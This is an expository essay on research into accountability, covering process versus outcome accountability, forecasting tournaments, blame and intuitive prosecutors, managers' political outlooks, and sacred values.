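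People who are held accountable for things they can't control also tend to protect themselves. Tetlock and Mellers describe several ways intelligence analysts might do this. They may stay close to the consensus, as some fund managers do, reasoning that they can't all be sacked. If they have already made a bad forecast, they may insist that it was right except for the timing, which is a form of defensive bolstering. They may also raise their scores without improving their work. When H. J. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, which cost the firm money. An analyst with an accuracy target could meet it by making a lot of easy predictions.

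Some outcomes are hard to score. If a government heeds a warning and averts the danger, the warning will look mistaken. A specialist who in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to break up in five to ten years was wrong about the timing but closer to the truth than most experts.

Process accountability avoids these problems by judging people on what they can control. The standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 mostly concern process, requiring analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly and consider alternative explanations. They also cover accuracy, with the caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish. Process accountability risks becoming box-ticking, because analysts may spend their effort on looking rigorous and reviewers may approve one another's reports as a courtesy. A manager who dislikes an unpopular view can also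 call the analyst's methods deficient. A record of results gives dissenters who turn out to be right some protection against this.

The social contingency model suggests a further problem. Accountability is most likely to make people self-critical when they do not know their audience's views, but a checklist shows them exactly what the audience wants. In the usual laboratory version of process accountability, people know only that they will have to explain themselves. At work, process accountability can range from that to a manual that specifies each step, and the closer it is to a manual, the easier it is to conform without thinking.

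### Laboratory comparisons

Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) compared process and outcome accountability in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*. Participants judged other people's attitudes, some expecting to be evaluated on their method and others on their accuracy. According to de Langhe, in *Contingencies*, the process group judged more consistently and was better calibrated.

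Siegel-Jacobs and Yates offered two explanations. The first is that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how, which they compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. The second is that people may feel they have less control over outcomes and perform worse under the stress. The stress explanation has little support so far. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga (2021) knows of only one study that measured stress under both kinds of accountability, and its participants reported similar levels.

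By 2011 most researchers thought process accountability was better than outcome accountability. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that its advantage depended on the task. In their first study, 131 students made 120 predictions of how popular mobile phones were with elderly customers, on a scale from 0 to 8, and learned the real score after each one. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Some students expected an interview about how they had made their predictions, and others expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

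For about half of the students, popularity followed a simple rule. Apart from some random noise, it was

popularity = 1 + 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 if the phone has the more popular version of a feature and 0 if it does not. For the rest, the researchers took this score (call it *s*) and transformed it:

popularity = 7 − ⅔(*s* − 4)²

Under this rule, phones with all three features or none of them score 1, and phones with one or two score higher. No feature is good or bad in itself, so a student has to learn which combinations are popular.

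Students who expected to justify their method predicted more accurately under the simple rule, but not under the complicated one. A second study, in which 87 students made predictions on a scale from 0 to 10, had the same result. Under the simple rule, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.46 with process accountability and 2.73 with outcome accountability. De Langhe and colleagues think that process accountability encourages people to work out what each feature contributes, but does not help them remember similar cases. In a third study, of 86 students, they fitted models of both strategies to each person's predictions, and only the feature-by-feature strategy explained the difference in accuracy. Process accountability helped only people who scored low on a reasoning test or described themselves as less inclined to reason things through. The others apparently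 worked out the rule without encouragement.

The complicated rule may have been too hard. A student who ignored the phones and always answered 4.65, the average score, would have had a typical error of about 2.3 even without the noise. The students who faced this rule in the first study had an average error of 2.35. They improved with practice, but so little that the result is weak evidence about complicated tasks that people can master. The three studies also had no group without accountability, so they can't show whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability did harm.

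Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to explain randomly chosen estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. Having to explain made no difference to accuracy or strategy, either in a complicated task (144 people) or in one with a simple additive rule (110 people). In the additive task, the typical error in the final test was 6.2 on a 50-point scale for people who had given explanations and 5.8 for the others. However, everyone earned money for accuracy, so the people who explained their estimates were also accountable for outcomes.

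Sluga repeated the simple-rule comparison with students from the same pool, and one of the original researchers reviewed his materials beforehand. Process accountability again seemed to improve accuracy, but the improvement was about half as large and the statistical evidence was equivocal. Unlike Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, Sluga found little difference in calibration. He notes that other researchers have failed to replicate Simonson and Staw's 1992 finding that people put less money into a failing product when they are accountable for their process. The laboratory evidence therefore favours process accountability, but less strongly than researchers believed in 2011.

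### A ten-month forecasting tournament

People in these experiments had about an hour to learn a rule that the experimenter already knew. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month task in which nobody knew the answers in advance. The researchers, who included Tetlock and Mellers, used a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, the 1,850 participants, 94 per cent of them graduates, could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities and written reasons, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

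The researchers randomly assigned 609 forecasters to process accountability, 619 to outcome accountability and 622 to a hybrid that weighted the two equally. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams, but accountability had much the same effects on both groups. Everyone first took a 90-minute online course that taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened and to review their past mistakes.

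Outcome-accountable forecasters could follow the course's advice or ignore it, since they were judged only on accuracy. They received scores as questions closed, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as forecasting often on each question and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well those reasons applied the course. The hybrid group received both kinds of score.

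To measure accuracy, the researchers used the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over the possible answers of (probability given − result)²

The outcome is coded as 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Someone who gives 75 per cent to an event that happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. Always answering 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5, a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible score is 2. The researchers averaged the forecasts of everyone in a condition and scored the average for each day that a question was open.

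The "equivalent probability" in the table is the probability someone would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to earn the same Brier score. The last column is about the forecasters' written reasons.

| Accountability | Brier score | Equivalent probability | Readers who revised their own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
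| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |

The outcome group's average forecasts were significantly more accurate than the process group's, by 0.23 standard deviations. Among individual forecasters, the gap was small. It was only just significant on the Brier score and not significant on the plain distance between forecast and result. The hybrid group's individual forecasters were about as accurate as the outcome group's.

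The gap also grew over the season. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who answer for results can try different strategies and keep what works, while people who answer for their method have reason to stay with standard practice. But the outcome group also had better feedback, since process-accountable forecasters could see how each question turned out but did not receive their Brier scores until the season was over. Some of the gap may therefore come from forecasters knowing how accurate they were rather than from being held accountable for it.

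In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. The process group had the most reason to use them but was the least accurate. One possible explanation is that good forecasters tend to link to sources and forecast often, and other people can copy these habits without becoming good forecasters. The researchers had tried to prevent such copying by not revealing exactly which habits they counted.

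A tournament also suits outcome accountability unusually well, because it involves enough predictions for luck to even out. If the two committee members had each awarded 137 grants instead of five, the weaker one would have had only about a one in twenty chance of matching the better one. Few jobs involve that many decisions with clear results in less than a year.

Process accountability did help forecasters share what they knew. Chang and colleagues showed the forecasters' written reasons, without their probabilities, to forecasters in another part of the tournament. These readers were most likely to revise their own forecasts after reading the process group's reasons (last column of the table). About 85 per cent of revisions improved accuracy, whichever group had written the reasons. A thousand readings of the process group's reasons would produce about 90 improved forecasts, compared with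 about 70 for the outcome group's. The researchers had asked for roughly this, since half of the process score depended on how useful other forecasters found the reasons. Both groups became better at what they were accountable for, as one would expect if people are intuitive politicians.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability, and the gap was much larger (0.28 against 0.41). They warn that the participants were not well matched. The group without accountability had no training and no feedback on its forecasts. The lack of feedback might explain the difference, but the lack of training probably doesn't, because outcome-accountable forecasters did just as well without training.

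### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

Intelligence agencies are usually held accountable for outcomes one conspicuous failure at a time. Critics said that American agencies had failed to connect the dots before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they had connected too many when investigators later found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing a threat issues warnings on weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms. Once it becomes known for false alarms, it demands stronger evidence, until it misses another threat.

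None of this makes the agency better at telling real threats from harmless ones, as with the three equally skilled analysts in their other 2011 work. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency assesses 100 unstable governments and 100 stable ones. The evidence about each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves overlap, with centres one standard deviation apart. Better methods could widen that gap to 1.5 standard deviations.

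| | Warnings about unstable governments | Warnings about stable governments | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods, after blame for a miss | 84 | 50 | 66 |
| Current methods, after blame for a false alarm | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Better methods, still mainly avoiding misses | 89 | 40 | 51 |
| Better methods, still mainly avoiding false alarms | 60 | 11 | 51 |

Blame moves the agency between the first two rows, which have the same total number of mistakes. Only better methods reduce that total, and they do so whichever kind of mistake the politicians it answers to fear more. Tetlock and Mellers argue that ping-pong makes better methods less likely, because agencies put their effort into justifying past judgements and giving policymakers the answers they want. Agencies may even prefer to keep their track records obscure, so that critics have less to attack.

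Later events can also change how people judge organisational reforms. After 2001, critics who wanted agencies to share more information faulted the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a shared network. In 2010 a soldier at a remote outpost in Iraq copied thousands of confidential documents from SIPRNet and leaked them, and the CIA's decision then looked wise. Once an event has happened, people tend to exaggerate how foreseeable it was, which makes it easy to find someone to blame.

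Tetlock and Mellers propose that both political parties agree in advance on how to score forecasts, and that agencies then use the scores to test how they select, train and reward analysts. They also want rival camps to agree on a fair test of their disagreements before the results are in. They concede that nobody knows how much better the agencies could become. The tournament has since shown that scoring geopolitical forecasts is practical for questions that close within months. It provides less evidence about disasters that happen too rarely for anyone to build a track record.

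### What colleagues accept as good reasoning

Judging people on their process requires a view of what a good process is, and departments in the same firm may disagree about that. In Brown's advertising experiment, *Do the Right Thing*, agency staff privately judged 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. When they expected to have to justify their predictions, account and research staff relied on the data more, while creative staff relied on it less.

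Brown's explanation is that supervisors in account and research departments tend to favour numbers, while those in creative departments favour empathy and personal judgement. Each group moved towards the kind of reasoning its own superiors would accept. Asking everyone at a meeting for their reasons may therefore push colleagues further apart.

Accountability did have one benefit. When the research data were a poor guide to what consumers would like, accountable staff gave more weight to their own judgement. The students in the dilution experiments, by contrast, used irrelevant facts more when they were accountable. Professionals probably find it easier to recognise worthless information in their own field. But accountability also made staff more confident in their predictions, accurate or not, whereas it had made Tetlock and Kim's participants less overconfident.

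### Relying on automated aids

Linda Skitka, one of Tetlock's co-authors on the 1989 experiment, also studied how accountability affects people's use of automated aids. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), written with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, distinguishes two mistakes. In an error of omission, people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the aid's advice even though more reliable information contradicts it. Participants made fewer of these mistakes when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Errors of omission came from lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission came from failing to take other information into account and from believing that the aid had better judgement.

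This fits the view that accountability corrects mistakes caused by inattention, since the information that contradicted the aid was available to anyone who looked. Accountability may not help in the same way when the adviser also gives reasons. If the grants committee member uses an AI system that recommends an application and writes a persuasive case for it, she can meet a demand for reasons by repeating that case. Holding her accountable for accuracy would give her a stronger incentive to check the recommendation, but only if the committee eventually finds out whether it was right.

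### From the laboratory to the workplace

Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, reviewed 57 empirical studies of accountability in organisations published since 1998 and found mixed results. Accountability is associated with greater job satisfaction, for example, but also with more tension at work. They emphasise that people respond to how accountable they feel, so two employees under the same rules may behave differently. Too little and too much accountability may both do harm. An experiment that compares some accountability with none can't detect this.

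Employees also have a history with the people they answer to. Hall and colleagues describe a theory in which politically skilled employees win their superiors' trust and then face fewer demands to explain themselves. A student who meets an audience once, in an experiment, has no chance to do this. Such experiments can therefore test whether an unfamiliar audience changes someone's thinking, but they are a poor guide to how having to explain oneself affects an employee after five years in the same office.

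In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska and colleagues found that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour in experiments from 1970 to 2016. They caution that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. According to their supplement, they searched for published articles, books and conference papers. Experiments in which accountability had no effect are probably less likely to be published, so the findings may overstate its benefits.

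Researchers also differ in what they mean by process and outcome accountability. Sluga points out that in some experiments outcome-accountable people must justify their results, while in others they only receive a score. If having to give an account matters in itself, as Tetlock's theory implies, these experiments test different treatments under the same name. How the request is worded may matter too, since asking politely for reasons can suggest trust, while demanding them can suggest suspicion.

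Almost all of this research concerns the people being held accountable. The review *Unaccounted for no more* notes that researchers have largely ignored how managers choose to hold subordinates accountable, although managers differ in how strictly and in what way they do so. Managers' choice between process and outcome accountability may depend on more than the task, since *Accountability and Ideology* links it to their political outlook.

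## Blame, political outlook and disputes over what counts as an error

In the social contingency model, Tetlock studies people who have to give reasons and assumes that somebody will ask for them. But asking is a burden. If the grants committee member hears that an applicant spent his last grant on a holiday, she has to confront him, listen to his excuses and perhaps make an enemy, even though the money was never hers. If nobody confronts cheats, honest applicants will have to compete with them, and some will start to cheat too. Following Durkheim, Tetlock argues that people want to protect the rules they live by even when a breach has not hurt them personally. He calls someone pursuing this goal an intuitive prosecutor, and claims that the goal changes how that person explains other people's behaviour.

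Psychologists who studied blame had already replaced the metaphor of the intuitive scientist with that of an "intuitive lawyer" around 1980, according to a 2015 history by Alicke and several colleagues. The new metaphor, which came from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, compared ordinary people judging a misdeed to a court deciding whether someone's part in causing a harm warrants a penalty. Unlike a court, which is supposed to be neutral, a prosecutor takes a side, so Tetlock's prosecutor metaphor implies that people sometimes lean towards guilt, and his theory has to specify when.

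### What turns people into prosecutors

Tetlock argues that people start to think like prosecutors when offences seem common and offenders seem to be getting away with them. They then accept excuses less readily, are quicker to attribute an offence to the offender's character (overattribution), and give more weight to the damage done. He expects them to relax again once they believe that offenders are being punished.

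Anyone who judges excuses can punish the innocent or acquit the guilty, and becoming stricter makes the second mistake less common but the first more common. Suppose a committee receives 100 excuses for late reports and can't check any of them, so it has to accept them all or reject them all. Rejecting an honest excuse always does 2 units of harm.

| What the committee believes | Harm from rejecting all | Harm from accepting all | Less harmful policy |
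|---|---|---|---|
| 30 excuses are false, and accepting a false one does 1 unit of harm | 70 × 2 = 140 | 30 × 1 = 30 | Accept |
| 60 are false, and accepting one does 1 unit | 40 × 2 = 80 | 60 × 1 = 60 | Accept |
| 30 are false, and accepting one does 2 units | 70 × 2 = 140 | 30 × 2 = 60 | Accept |
| 60 are false, and accepting one does 2 units | 40 × 2 = 80 | 60 × 2 = 120 | Reject |

The committee might move from 30 to 60 because it has come to think that cheating is common. It might move from 1 unit to 2 because so many cheats have escaped already that one more would convince everybody the deadline means nothing. In this example neither change is enough to make it strict, but the two together are. The general rule is to reject when

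share of excuses that are false > *R* ÷ (*R* + *A*)

where *R* is the harm of rejecting an honest excuse and *A* the harm of accepting a false one. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that makes *R* ten times *A*, so a court should convict only when it is more than 91 per cent sure.

Tetlock, Penny Visser and colleagues tested the triggers in experiments that Tetlock cited in the 2002 article and that appeared in 2007 as *People as Intuitive Prosecutors*. When participants believed that offences were common and usually went unpunished, they became less receptive to excuses and more punitive. Tetlock predicted this, but the table gives the same prediction for a committee that wants only to keep total harm down, because the fact that most offenders escape punishment is relevant to how strict to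 be. To show that people have adopted a prosecutor's frame of mind, an experimenter has to show that they become stricter even when what they have learned is irrelevant to how strict they should be.

### Anger carried over from another case

In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) told 133 undergraduates that they would take part in two short, unrelated studies. In the first, most of them watched a film clip of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Some had heard beforehand that the man received an appropriate punishment, others that he was caught but escaped punishment on a technicality, and others nothing about his fate. A fourth group saw no film.

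In the supposedly separate study, all participants judged four people whose conduct had harmed somebody. A parking attendant left a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolled into a passing motor scooter. A construction worker went home at the end of his shift without checking the boards over a gap in the pavement. A foreman kept an assembly line running after noticing a badly attached safety guard, and a worker lost two fingers. A car salesman sold a car with a defect he knew about. The researchers combined ratings of intent, recklessness, blame, deserved punishment and compensation into a punitiveness score.

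The film made its three audiences about equally angry. They averaged 4.18 on an eight-point scale of anger and related feelings, while students who had not seen it averaged 1.56. The groups differed in what their anger was associated with. The last two columns below show how strongly students' punishments were linked to their view of the person's intent (0 means no link), before and after the researchers controlled for anger.

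| What students heard about the attacker | Students | Variation in punitiveness that anger accounts for | Link between intent and punishment | The same link, allowing for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He received a fitting punishment | 27 | 3% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| He escaped punishment | 29 | 51% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Nothing | 50 | 1% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| No film | 27 | 0% | – | – |

Among students who thought the attacker had gone unpunished, angrier ones judged the parking attendant and the others more harshly. In the other groups, anger and harshness were unrelated. If hot-tempered people were simply more severe, the two would have been related in every group.

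Goldberg and colleagues also concluded that students in the unpunished group stopped paying attention to intent and punished out of anger alone, but the evidence for this is thin. In that group of 29, the link between intent and punishment fell to 0.26, which was not statistically significant, while the link between anger and punishment was only 0.29. A link of 0.37 was significant in the group that heard nothing, which had nearly twice as many students. The data can't establish that anger had replaced intent as an influence on punishment.

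The main result is also limited to which students within the group were harsh, and does not establish that the group as a whole was harsher than the rest. Eight students who knew that the attacker had escaped punishment were not particularly angry. They judged the four defendants somewhat more leniently than equally calm students who thought he had been punished, though the difference could be due to chance. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that these eight may have trusted the legal system enough to assume it had a good reason for letting him off.

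Those eight students also help answer an objection. A critic could say that the unpunished group had rationally concluded that the courts are failing and everyone else should be stricter. Goldberg and colleagues reply that no student reported a connection between the two studies, but this reply is weak because people can draw a lesson without noticing. A better reply is that calm students had heard the same news about the courts and were not strict, as they should have been if the critic were right.

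The researchers explain this by comparing an unpunished offence to an interrupted task, which people tend to remember better than a completed one (the Zeigarnik effect). Once the attacker is punished, people are just as angry, but their anger no longer affects how they judge anyone else. Students who were not told what happened to the attacker did not carry their anger over either, so people may need a definite reason to think that justice has failed before their anger affects other judgments.

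Accountability also restrains the intuitive prosecutor. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, had already used the same four cases. Their participants watched either a clip that made them angry or a neutral one, and were either accountable or anonymous. Anonymous participants let anger from the clip affect how they judged the unrelated cases, and accountability removed this effect. An intuitive prosecutor who has to give reasons is also an intuitive politician, and would not want to offer anger about a film as a reason.

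The social contingency model implies that the effect of accountability on harshness depends on the audience. A newspaper columnist who answers to furious readers knows what they want and can satisfy them most easily by sharing their fury. Accountability could well make an intuitive prosecutor in that position harsher.

### Punishing by the size of the harm

Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same three seconds. One drifts across the line and back, and the other hits a cyclist. Most people want a heavier penalty for the second driver, although only their luck differed. This severity effect looks like an error on the intuitive-scientist view, because the damage adds little to what the phone use already showed about the driver's character or intentions.

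There are reasonable arguments for basing blame on the damage done. Damage is some evidence of carelessness, because careless people cause more accidents. It is also easier to establish than a state of mind, so a penalty based on damage leaves less room for clever excuses. And people who know they will be held responsible for whatever happens have a strong reason to be careful.

In Tetlock's research on people as intuitive prosecutors, liberals and conservatives both punished more when the consequences were worse, but only conservatives defended doing so. Whether the harsher punishment is a bias can therefore depend on the principles of the person giving it. If two equally careless drivers cause different amounts of damage, a conservative who thinks people should answer for the damage they cause is applying a principle by punishing one more than the other. A critic who calls this an error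 would have to argue against the principle. A liberal who thinks penalties should depend on what people intended or could control, but gives the driver who did more damage twice the sentence, has made an error by the liberal's own standard. An experimenter could check for this by showing people both drivers side by side. Those who think the damage is irrelevant should then make the sentences equal, while those who think it matters should leave them unequal.

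Anger and blame may not fully explain why people punish more severe offences more harshly. *From Wrongdoing to Imprisonment* (Singh, Simons and colleagues, 2012), co-written by Tetlock, tested a model of how people get from learning of an offence to choosing a sentence. In the model, they decide what caused the offence, get angry, assign blame and form a wish for retribution or deterrence. Severity also had a direct effect on punishment. For example, if one of two drivers hits a cyclist, someone who blames both drivers equally might still want that driver to spend longer in prison.

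### What managers counted as mistakes

To find out whether people endorse some of the tendencies that psychologists call biases, Tetlock sent questionnaires in 1996 and 1997 to about 650 middle managers at an insurance company, two technology firms, a state education bureaucracy and US government agencies that dealt with national security. The 259 who replied read short descriptions of managers at work and rated how well various flattering and unflattering phrases fitted each manager.

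One fictional manager, J.M., takes a "no-excuses" approach because he thinks people are far too inventive at explaining away failure. He judges employees on results unless the circumstances are extreme. Another manager, L.V., always relies mainly on employees' own accounts of what went wrong at work and at home. J.M. is likely to commit the fundamental attribution error, while L.V. is likely to make the opposite mistake of believing every story.

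Tetlock measured two political outlooks. Traditional conservatives value obedience and strong leadership and doubt that most people can be trusted. Market libertarians trust free markets, distrust government and see people as rational and self-reliant. He also measured how much managers liked simple explanations and quick decisions. The table shows how many standard deviations approval rose or fell when each measure rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

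| Approval of a manager who | Traditional conservatism | Market libertarianism | Preference for simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts almost no excuses | +0.41 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Relies on employees' accounts | −0.36 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Thinks underconfidence worse than overconfidence | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.27 |

The libertarian figures for excuses are too small to distinguish from chance. Conservatives and libertarians both approved of overconfidence, but apparently for different reasons. The conservatives' approval was associated with the maxim "keep it simple, stupid" as a way of dealing with employees, and the libertarians' with a belief that progress depends on innovators who have the courage of their convictions.

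The managers also disagreed about preemptive self-criticism, a response that designers of accountability systems usually want. In one scenario, senior managers ask K.M. which projects to favour, and he can't guess what they would like to hear. He either responds with preemptive self-criticism, setting out the pros and cons of every project, or makes the strongest case he can for the most promising ones. Conservatives thought less of him than other managers did when he weighed both sides, and more of him when he took a stand. Busy senior managers may also prefer a clear recommendation.

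Managers' politics also predicted how they thought firms should be run. Managers on the right preferred companies that work only for their shareholders, while those on the left preferred companies that also answer to employees, customers and local communities. Traditional conservatives favoured small groups of executives who decide quickly, while managers on the left preferred executives who invite objections from many sides.

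These links partly reflect overlap between the measures. The conservatism scale includes the statement that most people are looking for ways of getting away with something, and the description of J.M. attributes much the same opinion to him. When Tetlock controlled for that statement and two others about exploitation and leniency, conservatism no longer predicted what managers thought of J.M. and L.V. Suspicion of other people seems to explain the links, and many suspicious people are not conservative. Only about 40 per cent of the managers replied, and outlook, preference for simplicity and background together explained about a quarter of the differences in their ratings of J.M.

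### Facts and values in the managers' reasons

Tetlock then interviewed 26 managers, most of them chosen because their views were unusually coherent. Those who worried about harsh judgement told stories of decent employees who went through a divorce or an illness and recovered because a boss was patient. Those who worried about leniency told stories of shirkers who gave one far-fetched excuse after another. A few of the tough managers said that people they had fired later sent them thank-you notes.

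When challenged, most managers admitted that their style had a drawback. Conservatives conceded that they might sometimes be too hard on people, and liberals that they might occasionally be "suckers". But they seldom raised the point themselves, and they tended to insist that their style avoided both the more common mistake and the more serious one. In the example of the committee's 100 excuses, strict managers believed that most excuses were false and that accepting a false one did great harm, while lenient managers believed the opposite on both points.

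These beliefs need not go together so neatly. How many employees lie is a question of fact, while how bad it is to wrong an honest one is largely a question of value. A manager could think most excuses are true and still detest being fooled. When someone's view of the facts always supports their values, they have probably adjusted one to fit the other, perhaps to make a habitual way of working easier to justify.

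Tetlock argues that evidence should make conservatives more lenient if they are strict because they overestimate how many people cheat. But if they are strict because they would accept many unfair judgements to avoid being fooled, he argues, evidence will not make them more lenient, and academics who keep presenting it may be wasting everyone's time.

*Accountability and Ideology* (2013) reports two studies of working managers. When the job was unspecified, conservatives preferred outcome accountability, which judges people by results, and liberals preferred process accountability, which judges them by the procedures they follow. The gap widened for efficiency in public schools and reversed for affirmative action. A general preference for rules or toughness can't explain the reversal, since each side preferred to judge people by results when it cared about those results.

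The managers agreed when they had clear evidence about whether employees were trustworthy and how closely success depended on effort. Much of their disagreement was therefore about facts, and they had been using their political views to fill in what they did not know. But when managers discovered that employees had subverted the system they preferred, they chose to adjust it rather than switch to the alternative, which looks like defensive bolstering.

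### Simple reasoning about slavery

Tetlock's own measure of complex reasoning gives little support to the idea that managers who like complexity are better thinkers and that the rest have found excuses for being hasty. In *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America*, Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson (1994) scored the integrative complexity of what politicians said and wrote in the years before the American Civil War. Abolitionists wanted to end slavery, while "fire-eaters" defended it and were willing to break up the country over it. Between them were free-soil Republicans, who opposed its spread into new territories, and Democrats allied with President James Buchanan, who were readier to accommodate the South.

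Politicians in the middle of the slavery debate reasoned in more complex ways than those at either end. Tetlock attributes this to conflicts between their values. Someone who disliked slavery but also prized the union of the states, or the property rights that slaveholders claimed, had to weigh these against each other. Abolitionists had no such conflict, because they saw nothing on the other side important enough to make compromise worth considering.

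Few people today think that the compromisers had the better moral view. The abolitionists, who were right, saw the question more simply, but so did the fire-eaters, who were appallingly wrong, so simplicity is not a sign of moral insight either. The integrative complexity score doesn't measure whether competing considerations deserve any weight, so a person who balances the freedom of millions against the convenience of slaveholders scores well for considering both.

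### Whether every standard becomes a matter of opinion

One objection is that if harshness is an error to a liberal and good management to a conservative, and complex reasoning is not better in itself, then calling something a bias seems only to express the speaker's politics. Probability theory would be just a standard preferred by people who value accuracy. There would also be no principled way to call a bigoted employer's prejudices errors, since they too serve his goals.

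Tetlock replies, again drawing on Lakatos, that reinterpreting an error as serving some goal counts only if it leads to new predictions that experiments confirm. If overattribution enforces norms, people should do more of it when offenders go free and less once offenders have been punished. In 1996, the conversational reading of the dilution effect passed such a test for accountable people but failed it for people with no audience. An explanation that could fit any mistake would not have distinguished between the two groups.

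Testable predictions are a good answer to the charge that Tetlock can excuse anything, but they don't settle how people ought to think. A confirmed prediction is evidence that people are pursuing the goal he attributes to them, but the goal may still be a bad one. Even if larger experiments confirmed every prediction about the prosecutor, the parking attendant would still have a complaint against anyone who blamed him more heavily because a stranger in a film had escaped punishment. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that most normative theories would call this carry-over inappropriate, but add that from a social-functional standpoint people can't separate blame from its social and emotional setting. That may be true as psychology, but the attendant can still reasonably ask people to try to separate them.

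The prosecutor's goal can also justify a way of acting without justifying the belief that usually comes with it. Tetlock compares the no-excuses manager to the legal doctrine of strict liability, which makes people liable for certain harms whether or not they were at fault. A court can apply this doctrine without believing that the defendant was careless. Similarly, a manager can penalise every missed deadline, because exceptions would encourage excuses, and still believe that a particular employee was unlucky. The policy does not justify concluding that the employee is lazy. The same distinction applies to overconfidence. Looking confident may help a manager lead a team, but if she is just as confident in private and often wrong, she is miscalibrated, whatever her political views.

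Much of the disagreement in the survey, however, does not require a choice between standards. Tetlock points out that formal theories of choice make few assumptions about the world. People supply the probabilities and values, and the theories specify how to combine them. In the example of the 100 excuses, the strict and lenient committees apply the same rule to different inputs, and neither makes a logical mistake. This leaves less room for relativism than the objection implies, because one input, the share of false excuses, is a fact that someone could find out.

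Tetlock and Mellers also separate accuracy from the question of which mistakes are worse in their proposal for scoring intelligence forecasts, since politicians who disagree about that question can still agree about who forecasts well. Some economists would expect competition to settle the remaining disagreement by driving out firms whose managers hold the wrong theory of human nature. Tetlock doubts this because markets have room for many kinds of firm, and strict and trusting companies may each attract employees who suit them.

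If a manager defends strictness by saying it deters shirking, a company could test that claim, for instance by relaxing the rule in half its offices for a year. Another manager might simply prefer wronging three honest employees to being fooled by one cheat. No experiment on how people think could show that this preference about whom to harm is mistaken, so anyone who objects to it will need a moral argument.

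## Sacred values and the limits of exchange

Rules are easier to enforce when people think the rules deserve obedience. In the 2002 article, Tetlock argues that people need to believe that the rules they live by rest on more than power or historical accident. Suppose an applicant offers the grants committee member £500 for a place on the shortlist. If the rule against bribes rests only on the funder's power to punish, she has no reason to refuse once she is sure nobody will find out. If she thinks the rule protects something higher, such as the fair treatment of applicants, taking the money is shameful even in secret. Tetlock calls people intuitive theologians when they protect such values from doubt and trade.

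A sacred value is one that a community treats as so important that its members must not compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. It need not be religious. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, count racial equality and personal autonomy as sacred to some political groups, much as faith in God is sacred to fundamentalists. They define sacred values by what a community professes, and note that people's choices may not match what they profess. An intuitive prosecutor reacts to someone who has broken a rule, whereas an intuitive theologian can take offence at someone who has only thought about breaking one.

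### Four forms of relationship

Communities differ in what they keep out of trade, so Tetlock needs a way to predict where the limits fall. He uses psychological anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people everywhere organise their dealings with one another in four basic ways. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) explain that each way makes some comparisons meaningful but not others.

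| Form of relationship | Everyday example | What people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | A family eats together and nobody counts the portions | Who belongs and who does not |
| Authority ranking | A recruit obeys a drill sergeant | Who ranks higher |
| Equality matching | Members of a car pool take turns to drive | How many turns someone owes |
| Market pricing | A customer pays a restaurant bill | How much something is worth in money |

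The rules of exchange for a meal depend on the relationship. After dinner at a restaurant, a customer must pay. After dinner at a colleague's house, the guest owes an invitation in return, and offering cash would be rude. If grown-up children asked their mother for the bill after she cooked for them, she would probably take it as a joke, and be hurt if they insisted.

Suppose a fifth person wants to join a car pool of four. Because her Mercedes is more comfortable than the other cars, she offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, which would count one ride with her as 1.6 rides with anyone else. Fiske and Tetlock expect the others to find this offensive. People make similar comparisons whenever they buy a car, but a car pool runs on equal turns, and her offer treats the rides as goods to be traded according to their value.

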